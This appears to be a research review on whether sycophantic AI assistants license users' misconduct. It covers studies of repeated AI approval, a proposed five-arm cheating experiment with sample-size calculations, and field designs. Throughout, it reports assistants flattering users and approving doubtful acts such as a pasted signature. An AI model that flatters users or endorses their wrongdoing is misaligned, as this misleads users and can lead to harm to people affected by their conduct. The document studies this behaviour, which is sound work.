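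Dana wouldn't learn this immediately. In the experiment, each rating closed about 4% of the gap between what participants expected and what they got. At that rate, 12 approvals in a row would remove about 40% of the surprise, and 50 would remove nearly 90%. Each person in the three-week trial received at least 84 replies, so under this model, praise would have lost most of its effect by the end. That fits the flat self-ratings, although they would also be flat if the praise had never had any effect.

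*Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper et al., 2022) reanalyzed these data along with data from other participants, 121 people in all. A model in which self-esteem follows how fast approval is changing fit the data better than the original model did. An assistant that became more flattering might therefore lift users' self-esteem for a while, and OpenAI's April 2025 update could have done this. An assistant that had always flattered them would not have this effect.

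These experiments are only indirect evidence about moral licensing. They measured how good people felt at that moment, not how moral they thought they were, and the approval came from supposed strangers who merely liked or disliked them. Will and colleagues also describe a person's lasting sense of worth as an accumulation of past approval, so years of praise might affect it in ways that a few weeks can't.

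A larger trial suggests that an AI's warmth loses some of its appeal over time too. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more formal. At the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

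Yet participants grew more attached to the AI over the same month, especially to the friendly versions, as measured by their sadness when conversations ended. So users might keep seeking approval after it stops giving them much pleasure. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

The effects of agreement may last longer with repeated use than those of warmth. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood over time, while those who used Ibrahim's sycophantic AI felt slightly more understood over 12 sessions, even though that AI kept no memory between sessions. The two studies also used different models and topics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

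Rathje and colleagues found that a brief conversation with an agreeing chatbot made people more likely to see themselves as better than average, but 12 conversations in Ibrahim's trial had no detectable effect. The boost may fade before the next conversation. It might also depend on the subject, since Rathje's participants were discussing politics, where agreement can make someone feel well informed.

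Even under generous assumptions, the trial suggests that any licensing through self-image would be small. If self-ratings rose by 0.17 standard deviations, the top of the plausible range, and this were a rise in moral self-image, cheating would increase by only about 0.06 standard deviations, based on the estimate from the Hungarian die-roll experiment. This figure is rough and doesn't cover the other routes to licensing.

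The two accounts of licensing make different predictions about repeated approval. If approval earns moral credits, a month of it could give Dana enough to offset a single large lapse, even if the later compliments had little emotional effect. If it supplies credentials, the first few approvals should have most of the effect, and the rest would add little because Dana would already feel sure of being a good person. No one has tested either prediction with repeated praise.

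### Excuses and drifting standards

If the assistant approves of almost everything, its approval of the signature is weak evidence that the signature was acceptable, but Dana can still cite it as an excuse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on the outcomes that Cheng and colleagues had measured. Learning that an assistant flatters everyone may therefore not protect users from its influence.

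People also seem to become more receptive to an AI's advice as they use it. In the five-day trial reported in *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Their willingness to accept its suggestions rose a little with every session, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about them, and they came to see it as more competent. But every participant talked to an AI, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions five times. The researchers also didn't vary how approving the chatbot was.

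Each excuse applies to a particular act, so repeated affirmation would excuse more acts without making each excuse stronger. Suppose Dana tells an assistant about one doubtful act a month, and its approval raises the chance that Dana repeats the act from 20% to 30%. Over a year, Dana can be expected to repeat 3.6 of the 12 acts rather than 2.4. That is 50% more lapses without any spillover to acts the assistant hadn't approved. A researcher who counted only the total could easily mistake this for licensing.

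Some users ask an AI for permission before they act, which gives them a chance to share the responsibility. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They describe users who addressed the AI as "Master" or "guru" and asked "can I" or "may I" about daily routines, money and relationships. These are extreme cases, and the most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Leib's die-roll experiment also gave little sign that shared responsibility makes people lie more, so sharing responsibility with an AI probably contributes less to unethical behavior than the excuse the AI provides.

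Repeated affirmation would do more damage if it shifted a user's standards than if it only excused each act separately. Dana first pastes a signature onto the record of a training session that took place, then onto the record of one that ended early, and then onto the record of one that Dana meant to schedule but never did. If the assistant approves each time, each act makes the next look like a small step, although Dana would have refused to start with the last one.

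For repeated affirmation to have a cumulative effect, the effect of one conversation has to last until the next. An experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that it could, since a chatbot's arguments for leniency still affected moral judgments two weeks later. They point out that when people adjust their views to match other people's, the change usually fades within about three days. If chatbots do have longer-lasting effects, someone who talks to one every other day would start each conversation before the effect of the previous one had worn off.

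But the effects of separate conversations can't simply add up. The chatbot in that experiment lowered ratings of immorality by half a point on a nine-point scale. If the effects added up, eight such conversations would lower ratings by four points, turning a serious wrong into a minor one, which is hard to believe. Later conversations presumably have less effect, and at some point users would notice that they were defending something they used to condemn. In Ibrahim's trial, people's certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. That doesn't support a steady build-up, though people could become more lenient without becoming more certain.

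Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed the advice itself and found that the sycophantic AI's was less prosocial and more self-focused than the advice from the other two. A user who hears such advice every few days gets a slanted sample of opinion about what people owe each other. The trial doesn't show whether users adopt these standards.

The transcripts studied by Sharma and colleagues don't show drift either. In their main examples of actual harm, people acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, or sent messages the AI had written and later regretted sending them. One common reaction was "it wasn't me". These people had new false beliefs or acted against their own values, whereas drift would change the values themselves. Transcripts are unlikely to reveal drift, because a user whose standards have slipped has no reason to mention it.

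### Fewer second opinions

Friends and colleagues who object are a check on bad behavior, and an assistant could weaken that check by taking their place. Without the assistant, Dana might have mentioned the signature to a colleague, who would have said that the supervisor ought to know about it. This effect differs from licensing as psychologists describe it, because it doesn't require Dana to feel more virtuous. It could still influence conduct that Dana never discussed with the assistant, since the same colleague might also have objected to other things.

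The three-week trial gives this possibility partial support. People with the sycophantic AI moved toward it as a source of advice, mostly because it made them feel understood. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03). The researchers didn't report the outcome that matters here, whether participants discussed their dilemmas with those people less often.

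*Tailored to you* raises a similar concern about AI advice in general. After five days, people in two of its three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. One group used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and the other used one that knew nothing about them. The third group, whose chatbot used their answers to an earlier survey, showed no such drop. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from survey answers seems more like a machine and is harder to treat as a substitute for a person. Because the study had no group without AI, it can't show how much of the drop came from the conversations.

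The effect on behavior would probably be small. Suppose Dana raises ten doubtful plans a year with a blunt colleague, who talks Dana out of four. If the assistant replaced one of the ten conversations, Dana would carry out an average of 0.4 more plans a year. The effect would be larger for someone who had only one candid friend or who stopped asking people altogether. It would not change acts that people never mention to anyone, which probably include the mileage claim.

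### Is a chatbot an audience?

Rotella and colleagues found convincing signs of licensing only when someone could see what participants did, so it matters whether users treat a chatbot as an observer. For their reputation theory to apply, users would have to care, at least implicitly, about how they look to the chatbot. The same chatbot would also have to be the observer when they are next tempted, because a good reputation with one observer is of little use with another.

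Much of the evidence suggests that people feel less watched by a machine. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarizes studies in which people who thought they were dealing with a computer worried less about disclosing things and did less to manage the impression they made. It also mentions findings that distrust can outweigh this effect when the stakes are high, as in health care. Cohn's experiment on cheating in front of a machine also suggests that people feel less watched by one.

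But a chatbot can become more of an audience if it behaves like a person. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues with two survey chatbots. People felt more social presence with the more humanlike one, disclosed more to it, and gave it more answers that made them look good, as people do in front of someone whose opinion matters to them.

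This is more informative than the large body of research on how much people tell chatbots. People confide in friends because they trust them and in strangers because they'll never see them again, so disclosure alone doesn't show whether people see a chatbot as an observer. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. They may have felt close to the chatbot, or forgotten that anything was listening.

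Repeated conversations could make chatbots seem more like observers. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. They disclosed more over time and came to see the robot as more social and competent. After a month in Kirk's trial, people who used the friendly AI saw it as relatively more of a friend and less of a tool.

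Persistent memory should matter even more, because an assistant that forgets Dana after each conversation can't hold a lasting opinion of Dana. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots. One introduced itself as a stranger who would forget the user, and the other said it would remember. Each person had two conversations on separate days, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger, and some said it felt less judgmental. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the chatbot with a memory more.

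This suggests that people treat a chatbot with a memory somewhat like an acquaintance whose judgment they might have to live with. Reactions vary, though. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), one user said a chatbot's recall of earlier conversations made it feel "like a person, but also a robot", while another found the recall unsettling. Memory may also have effects unrelated to reputation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalization can make assistants more sycophantic, which would increase the approval users receive.

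Even when a chatbot feels like a person, it is usually not the audience that will judge the user's later behavior. Dana's assistant approved of the signature, but the mileage claim goes to an employer who knows nothing about that conversation. On the reputation theory, Dana has earned some leeway only with the assistant. At most, the theory predicts that Dana will take more liberties with the assistant, perhaps by describing the next lapse less honestly or asking for help with something worse.

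That would change if the assistant also filled out Dana's expense forms. The same assistant would then have praised Dana's conscientiousness and handled the claim, much like the single experimenter in the licensing studies. If Dana's employer supplied the assistant, Dana might suspect that a manager could read the conversations. The manager would then be the audience, and Dana would have good reason to behave better.

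### Which effects are most plausible?

The table ranks the possible effects of repeated approval from most to least plausible. The ranking is a judgment, and the link from attitudes to misconduct is inferred in every row.

| Effect of repeated approval | Kind of effect | Closest evidence from repeated or lasting effects | Further inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users repeat or defend approved acts | Direct endorsement effect | Stronger intentions to act on advice over three weeks | Users carry out harmful advice as readily as harmless advice |
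| Users accept worse versions of those acts | Between direct endorsement and spillover | One chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasted two weeks | Approval has the same effect as argument, and the changes build up |
| Users hear fewer objections from other people | Possible harmful spillover | A small shift toward AI as an adviser, but no less time with others | Users discuss doubtful plans less often |
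| Users neglect the other person in a dispute | Direct endorsement effect | More self-focused advice from a sycophantic AI | Users adopt the AI's focus |
| Users feel more moral and do unrelated wrong | Moral licensing | No detectable rise in self-ratings | Moral self-image rises anyway and increases cheating |
| Users feel they have earned leeway with an observer | Moral licensing | Mixed evidence that people treat chatbots as observers | The leeway extends to people who never saw the approval |

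Repeating approved acts comes first because it requires the fewest assumptions, and because the die-roll experiments found a similar effect on real behavior after a single piece of AI advice. Drift from approved acts to others comes next because it starts from the same effect and only requires users to see the acts as similar. Drift could be more harmful, since it has no obvious stopping point.

The loss of objections ranks above neglect of the other person mainly because Ibrahim's trial found a change in where people wanted to go for advice. In the single-conversation study, approval didn't make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less, which is evidence against neglect. Weeks of self-focused advice might still have those effects.

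The two forms of licensing rank last for different reasons. The early steps of the self-image route have been tested reasonably well, and repeated approval had no visible effect on them. The audience route has hardly been tested with chatbots, and it could rank higher if assistants with long memories start handling the tasks in which people are tempted to cheat.

Repeated person praise could also improve behavior. In a 1975 experiment, the closest study of repeated praise followed by a measure of conduct, praise for tidiness reduced littering. The participants were schoolchildren, so the result is weak evidence about adults and expense claims. But there is still no behavioral evidence that repeated praise licenses misconduct, so both the direction and the size of the effect in the fifth row are uncertain.

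## What laboratory experiment could detect licensing by a chatbot?

An experiment could detect licensing by randomly varying what an AI assistant tells people about something they did, and then giving them a chance to cheat at something else. Researchers have already used each part of this design, but nobody seems to have combined them. The main obstacle is sample size, because detecting a small effect on conduct takes thousands of people. The exact number depends on how the researchers measure cheating.

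### A small wrong to talk about

Participants need to have done something slightly wrong, and ideally they should all have done the same thing. Cheng and colleagues used real conflicts from people's lives and had to turn away more than half of the people they recruited. A researcher also can't easily give someone a chance to repeat an act from their private life.

A paid job would avoid both problems. Participants could type up a batch of handwritten training records and tick a box to certify that they compared every entry with the original twice. The second comparison is dull and earns nothing extra, so many people will probably skip it and tick the box anyway. Like Dana's pasted signature, this is a small false statement on a record that is probably accurate. The software can detect the false statement by logging which originals people reopened.

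Everyone then writes a short account of how they did the job, including any shortcuts. The researchers keep the people who skipped the second check and admitted it, then randomly assign them to one of five groups. This leaves out people who would hide a shortcut, but they presumably wouldn't tell a chatbot about it either. The researchers select people before assigning them because excluding people afterwards, for instance for brushing off a compliment, could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

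### Five arms

| Arm | What the participant gets | What a comparison with the neutral AI shows |
|---|---|---|
| Act approval | "Ticking the box was fine, since you were careful the first time" | The effect of approving the act |
| Person praise | "You're clearly an honest person", with no verdict on the box | The effect of praising the person |
| Neutral AI | Questions about the job and help with wording the account | (This arm is the baseline) |
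| Challenging AI | "You shouldn't have ticked it, because someone may rely on that record" | The effect of criticism |
| No AI | More time to write about the job, with no reply | The effect of talking to an AI at all |

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a good template for four of these arms. The researchers made the challenging AI by adding a hidden earlier exchange to the neutral AI's instructions, in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

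That trial wasn't designed to separate approval of an act from praise of a person, though, and its no-AI group only filled out surveys at the beginning and end. The other groups discussed questionable decisions over 12 sessions, which might make people feel guilty or relieved regardless of how the AI replies. A better no-AI group would write about the shortcut for as long as the others chat.

The person praise arm is the hardest to build, because someone who admits to skipping a check and hears "you're so conscientious" may reasonably conclude that skipping it was fine. The chatbot could instead tell the user that it was honest to mention the shortcut, without commenting on the shortcut itself. Praising the user's typing would be a mistake, because it would test praise for competence, which seemed to affect cheating differently from praise for goodness in the experiments with children.

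Dana's assistant approved of the act and praised the person in the same reply, as real assistants often do. A sixth arm could combine approval and praise, but it would raise the cost by a fifth and do little to separate the two claims.

### Two choices, in private or before an observer

After the conversation, participants face two temptations. One is another batch of records with the same box to tick. If more people certify falsely after act approval than after talking to the neutral AI, that is a direct endorsement effect. The other is a game in which people can earn money by lying. It should share as little as possible with the first job, so it should not involve records, checking or a box. More lying in this game would be a harmful spillover.

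The two choices could affect each other. Someone who has just falsely ticked the box again may feel guilty and play the game honestly. The researchers can randomize the order and check whether the results hold when they count only each person's first choice, although that check halves the sample for each outcome.

Half of the participants in each arm would make these choices in private, and the other half in front of an observer, such as a research assistant on a video call who has read the conversation. The same observer should stay until the end, as Rotella and colleagues advise. In the money game, the observer must hear what participants report without seeing the true outcome, or nobody could lie undetected.

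### Reading the results

All the differences in this table are from the neutral AI.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Act approval leads to more false certification but doesn't affect the money game | Direct endorsement effect |
| The same result, but people also judge a stranger's false certification more mildly, and the challenging AI has the opposite effects | Plain persuasion |
| Person praise leads to more lying in the money game | Moral licensing |
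| Person praise leads to less lying in the money game | Moral consistency |
| Act approval leads to more lying in the money game, but person praise doesn't | Harmful spillover, possibly from an excuse that fits both acts |
| The challenging AI leads to less lying, and neither kind of approval has an effect | Effect of criticism, not licensing |

A direct endorsement effect could come from plain persuasion. If the assistant convinces people that the second check is pointless, they should think so whoever skips it, and an equally good argument for the check should push them the other way. With an excuse, someone can think "it was fine in my case" and still disapprove when a colleague does it. Asking about a stranger who skips the check separates persuasion from excuse-making. But people who have just certified falsely have a motive to call it harmless, so the researchers could ask a randomly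 chosen fifth of each arm before the choices and everyone else afterwards.

The fifth row of the table is the easiest to misread. An excuse such as "nobody reads these records" could also justify lying in a game that nobody monitors. In that case, participants would lie because of a bad argument rather than because they felt like good people. The case for licensing through moral self-image would be stronger if person praise had the same effect, or if self-image rose along with the lying.

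### Ways to measure dishonesty and generosity

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig) reviewed 565 experiments on dishonesty. In most of the usual tasks, participants receive private information and can earn money by misreporting it.

In a coin-flip task, participants toss a coin in private and win a prize if they report heads. A die-roll task pays more for higher numbers, so people can lie a little, by reporting a 4 after rolling a 3, or a lot, by reporting a 6. In a sender–receiver game, two participants are paid according to which of two options the receiver chooses. Only the sender ever sees the payments, and sends the receiver a true or false message about which option to choose. A donation task lets people give away some of their earnings.

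| Task | What it reveals about one person | Who loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Nothing, only roughly how many people in a group lied | The researchers | Luck hides most of the lying |
| Die roll | Nothing definite, though the group's reports can separate small lies from full ones | The researchers | Luck again |
| Sender–receiver | Whether the message was true | Another participant | Some people send a true message expecting the receiver not to believe it |
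| Donation | The exact amount given | A charity | It measures generosity, not honesty |

A coin or die game comes closest to Dana's mileage claim, because in both cases an organization pays out money based on a report it can't check. Donations would be a poor main outcome, because an experiment that measured only giving could miss a real increase in cheating. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing on average when researchers measured bad behavior, but not when they measured good behavior.

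Researchers should use the same task and prize in every arm rather than compare their cheating rates with those from other experiments. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) object in *Meaningless Means #3* that such averages mostly reflect which studies researchers happened to run. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from one project in which the prize was a chocolate, which many people may not have thought worth lying for. Gerlach and colleagues replied that the gap between the tasks was still 20 percentage points after they corrected some errors, but agreed that controlled studies are the best way to learn about causes.

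### Does lying about a die predict anything else?

There is fairly good evidence that cheating games predict dishonesty elsewhere. For *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) recruited 279 public transport passengers in Lyon to roll a die with three colors, worth €0, €3 and €5. Honest players would report the €5 color a third of the time. Passengers with a valid ticket that day reported it 46% of the time, and those without one 64%.

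These percentages understate the difference in lying, because a third of each group really did roll the best color. If nobody lied to get less money, about 19% of the ticket holders who rolled something worse claimed the €5 anyway, compared with 46% of those without a ticket.

Other studies found similar results. Cohn and Maréchal (2018) found that middle and high school students who cheated in a laboratory task were also more likely to disrupt class, skip homework and miss school. Schild, Lilleholt and Zettler (2021), in *Behavior in cheating paradigms is linked to overall approval rates of crowdworkers*, found a link between online workers' behavior in cheating tasks and how often clients accept their work. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025), 1,916 people had three opportunities to cheat, up to three years apart, with different tasks and rewards. In most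 cases, their dishonesty was strongly consistent.

Dai and colleagues mention an exception, a study of open-air market sellers in which cheating in a game with no realistic context had little relation to cheating in the market, although only 17 of the sellers were dishonest.

Games about generosity are worse at predicting behavior outside the laboratory. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared several of them with real social behavior and found that they explained it poorly. In the earlier studies it reviewed, the average correlation between games and behavior outside the laboratory was 0.14, so a game explained about 2% of the differences in people's behavior.

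Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, made the game more realistic by adding a recipient in real need, money that participants had earned, and a face-to-face request. Behavior in the game then predicted much more accurately whether people gave to a charity collector outside, but it was no better at predicting their interest in volunteering. Realism therefore seems to help only with the behavior that the game imitates. A researcher worried about expense claims might do better with a simulated claim form than with a die roll.

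These correlations show that a task can identify people who tend to cheat. A licensing experiment must instead assume that a reply that increases lying in the game would also increase dishonesty outside it. There is much less evidence for this. Dai and colleagues cite one encouraging example, a 2013 study by Armantier and Boly in which changes to a bribery experiment had similar effects in the laboratory and in the field.

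The Lyon experiment also supports having a challenging arm separate from the baseline. Dai and colleagues recruited 35 passengers who had just paid a fine for traveling without a ticket, and only 43% reported the €5 color, compared with 64% of the other passengers without tickets. Criticism from an AI could likewise make people more honest for a while. However, people who pay a fine on the spot may already be more honest than other fare dodgers.

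### How many people?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a difference of d standard deviations between two arms, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of experiments to reach significance. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

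| Effect (d) | People per arm | All five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 315 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,960 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | 49,000 |

Rotella and colleagues estimated an effect of about 0.5 for observed participants, and the higher of Kuper and Bott's two corrected averages is slightly below 0.2. In the last row, praise affects cheating only through self-image. The effect of praise on self-image and the effect of self-image on cheating are both set at 0.2, which gives a combined effect of 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour. At that rate, half-hour sessions with 49,000 people would cost about $294,000, plus any winnings from the money game.

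Testing the two links separately seems to require far fewer participants. An experiment with 392 people per arm could show that praise raises self-image, and about 200 people would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between self-image and cheating. But the correlation wouldn't show that self-image causes cheating, since people who think highly of themselves may differ in other ways. Separate tests would also miss any effect of praise on cheating that doesn't go through self-image.

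These figures assume a direct measure of cheating. Suppose the true share of people willing to cheat rises from 20% after the neutral AI to 25% after praise. For a comparison between two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the researchers could see whether each person cheated, they would need about 1,090 people per arm (7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05²).

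With an anonymous coin flip, researchers see only how many people claim to have won. Half of the honest people win by luck, and everyone willing to cheat claims a win. When 20% are willing to cheat, 60% of the group reports a win (half of the honest 80%, plus the other 20%). When 25% are willing, 62.5% does. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, and lucky honest players make the results noisier. The experiment therefore needs about 5,960 people per arm, more than five times as many as if researchers could see who cheated.

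A game measures willingness to cheat better when it is harder to win honestly. If only rolling a six wins the prize, five out of six people willing to cheat will have to lie to get it.

| How the researchers measure cheating | Result after neutral AI | Result after praise | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see each person cheat or not | 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| Anonymous die that pays only for a six | 33.3% | 37.5% | 2,060 |
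| Anonymous coin flip | 60% | 62.5% | 5,960 |

More flips per person would also reduce the number of people needed. With ten flips, the experiment would need only about 1,580 people per arm if everyone willing to cheat claimed ten wins. But Gerlach and colleagues note that most people who cheat limit their cheating so that they can still appear honest, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

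Testing whether an observer matters would require a much larger sample. To find out whether praise has an effect that is 0.2 larger in front of an observer than in private, researchers would need about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all. Detecting an overall effect of 0.2 would take a quarter as many. It would make sense to run the private version first, with only the person praise, act approval and neutral arms, and add the rest if the budget allows.

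### The price of seeing who cheats

Observing whether each participant cheats can change how they behave, so it is a less obvious choice than it looks from the table. Gerlach and colleagues cite experiments in which people lied less when the experimenter could see the true outcome.

The change isn't the same for everyone. In the Lyon experiment, 33 passengers had no ticket but said they never traveled without one, so they probably cared about looking honest. In the private die game, they lied roughly as much as the passengers who admitted to dodging fares. In a second game, researchers could see whether people bought a ticket for an imaginary bus, and these passengers cheated less than their behavior with the die would suggest. Dai and colleagues conclude that tasks where researchers can see cheating may underestimate the dishonesty of people who care about their image.

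Moral credentials may affect these people most. If they stop cheating whenever someone can check, an observable task could remove the effect the researchers want to measure. But if licensing depends on reputation, an observer might make it stronger. The direction of the observer's effect is uncertain, so a result from observed cheating wouldn't necessarily apply to a mileage claim that nobody will check.

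Researchers could instead record cheating in secret. In one version of a puzzle task that Gerlach and colleagues describe, participants report how many puzzles they solved, and a hidden code lets the researchers match each report to the person's worksheet. A computer could also secretly log coin flips. Half the participants would win honestly, without showing whether they would have cheated after losing, so the experiment would need about 2,180 people per arm. If the researchers rigged the coin so that everyone lost, they would need about 1,090.

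Both methods deceive participants, and Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in experiments that used deception, perhaps because people suspect a trick, though this is only a correlation. An anonymous die roll that pays participants for reporting a six seems the best compromise. It needs about as many people as a logged coin flip, and participants really are unobserved.

### Keeping the two stages apart

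If participants realize that the money game measures how the conversation affected them, they may behave as they think the researchers want, or make a point of being honest. To hide the connection, the researchers can present the stages as two short studies by separate teams, with different designs and contact names.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez went further to disguise their charity collection. Students came to the laboratory on two days and did only unrelated tasks on the second. The researchers then paid them €15 in small notes and coins, so that they could give any multiple of 10 cents, and let them out one at a time, about three minutes apart. Each student had to cross a campus square where a woman in a university T-shirt was collecting for a well-known charity. Other groups skipped the earlier games and met the same collector, so the researchers could check whether the games had changed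 how much people gave.

A chatbot experiment could copy this by having people claim travel costs a few days later on a seemingly routine form. That would resemble Dana's situation and test whether an effect lasts. But some participants drop out during a delay. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the AI arms didn't complete all the sessions. With the same losses, researchers who wanted 1,570 people per arm at the end would need to start with about 1,860. If criticism annoyed people into quitting, the challenging arm would also be left with unusually patient participants, so researchers should compare dropout between arms. Ibrahim and colleagues did this and found no significant difference.

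An observer makes it harder to hide the link between the two supposedly unrelated studies, because the same person has to be present for both and participants may see the connection. The observer could say that they are supervising the whole session for both teams.

### Did the replies do what they were supposed to?

A null result means little if the AI never praised anyone convincingly. Ibrahim and colleagues checked their AIs by testing the models before the study, having another AI judge a sample of the actual conversations, and asking participants how much validation and challenge they had received.

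Participants in the licensing experiment would need to answer separately whether the assistant thought the shortcut was acceptable and whether it thought well of them. Act approval should mainly change their answers to the first question, and person praise their answers to the second. Participants in the neutral arm need the same questions, in case they take the assistant's replies as approval, as people often did in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

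These questions should come after both choices so that they don't reveal the study's purpose. Moral self-image is harder to measure because the researchers want to know it before people choose, but rating their own honesty may remind people to be honest. The researchers could measure it beforehand in a random fifth of each arm to see whether praise raised it, and compare this fifth's behavior with everyone else's to see whether the question itself had an effect.

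Participants may also think the assistant speaks for the researchers and take its approval as permission. This may have happened when Leib and colleagues gave people advice to lie. It would help to tell participants that the assistant is a commercial product with no knowledge of the study's rules. At the end, researchers could also ask participants whether they thought the researchers would mind.

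### Making a null result informative

Researchers should preregister the smallest effect that would still matter. Expecting an effect as large as the published ones is risky here. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analyzed 286 results from 99 articles in the collection by Gerlach and colleagues. About 69% were statistically significant, but Bartoš estimated that only 38% of those would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. The articles all appeared before 2019, so newer work may be better.

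A reasonable smallest effect to test for might be 0.1. If 20% of people would cheat anyway, an effect of that size means about 4 more in 100 would. That is small for one user, but it could add up if hundreds of millions of people use assistants that approve too readily.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, which a nonsignificant result in an ordinary test can't. The researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If it does, they can reject effects as large as the smallest effect of interest in either direction.

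An experiment with 1,713 people per arm has an 80% chance of passing this test if praise has no effect at all. Its 90% interval will extend about 0.056 on each side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.03, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09, and the researchers can conclude that any licensing is smaller than the size they decided would matter. An estimate of 0.06 gives an interval from roughly 0 to 0.12, so they can't tell whether licensing is large enough to matter.

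The result of an equivalence test depends on the chosen limit. In the three-week trial, the 90% interval for the sycophantic AI's effect on how people rated themselves against the average person was about −0.03 to 0.15, estimated from the published p-value. This would pass a test with a limit of 0.2 but fail one with a limit of 0.1.

A registered report would also help, because a null result on licensing would otherwise be less likely to be published. Bartoš recommends the format for dishonesty research.

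### Debriefing

At the end, the researchers need to tell people in the approving arms that the assistant had instructions to approve whatever they said, and that its reply was not a judgment of their work. People in the challenging arm should hear the same about its criticism. A general statement that "some participants received scripted feedback" might leave people thinking that their own feedback was sincere.

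Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments could last for two weeks, so the researchers should also check that the debriefing works. They could ask people again how acceptable it is to certify a check that never happened, and give a fuller explanation to anyone whose answer hasn't changed. If the travel claim comes a week after the conversation, the debriefing has to wait until then, and some people will believe for that week that a false certification was fine. This is a good reason to use a trivial falsehood about typing rather than something as serious as a forged signature.

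## How could harmful conduct be measured in everyday use?

Researchers could measure harmful conduct in everyday use by randomly varying how an assistant treats its users for weeks or months, then checking records of what those users did elsewhere. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest studies either varied the assistant and measured feelings, or measured everyday conduct without varying anything. Laboratory cheating is a weak substitute, because lying about a die roll takes a few seconds and risks nothing, whereas padding a mileage claim could get an employee fired.

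| Design | Question | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Long trial that gives each person one style of assistant | Do weeks of approval change conduct? | Dropout, and participants who use other assistants |
| Random style for each conversation | Does approval of an act make that act likelier? | Effects that last into the next conversation |
| Company experiment that holds back a model change | Does a real product change affect conduct? | Conduct the company can't see, and other changes in the same release |
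| Sudden model update | Did conduct shift when the assistant changed? | Other events at the same time, and users who leave |

### Long trials

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for varying the strength of an assistant's behavior. They added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal calculations at five strengths, from cold and formal to very friendly. Steering was harder for users to undo than written instructions. In simulated chats where the user asked for a different style midway, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. A licensing trial would need this stability because users who want reassurance will ask the assistant for it.

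Testing several levels of friendliness was also useful. Attachment to the AI peaked at a moderate level and fell at the highest, so a trial that compared only extreme flattery with none might miss harm from the milder flattery that real products offer. But sycophancy rose with friendliness, from 37% on a standard test in the coldest version to 89% in the warmest. A licensing trial would have to vary approval without varying warmth.

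Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI in one session and returned a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds that they did were twice as high after a month of conversations as in the single-session study. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so they can't attribute the difference to repeated conversations. A licensing trial should also randomize the number of conversations.

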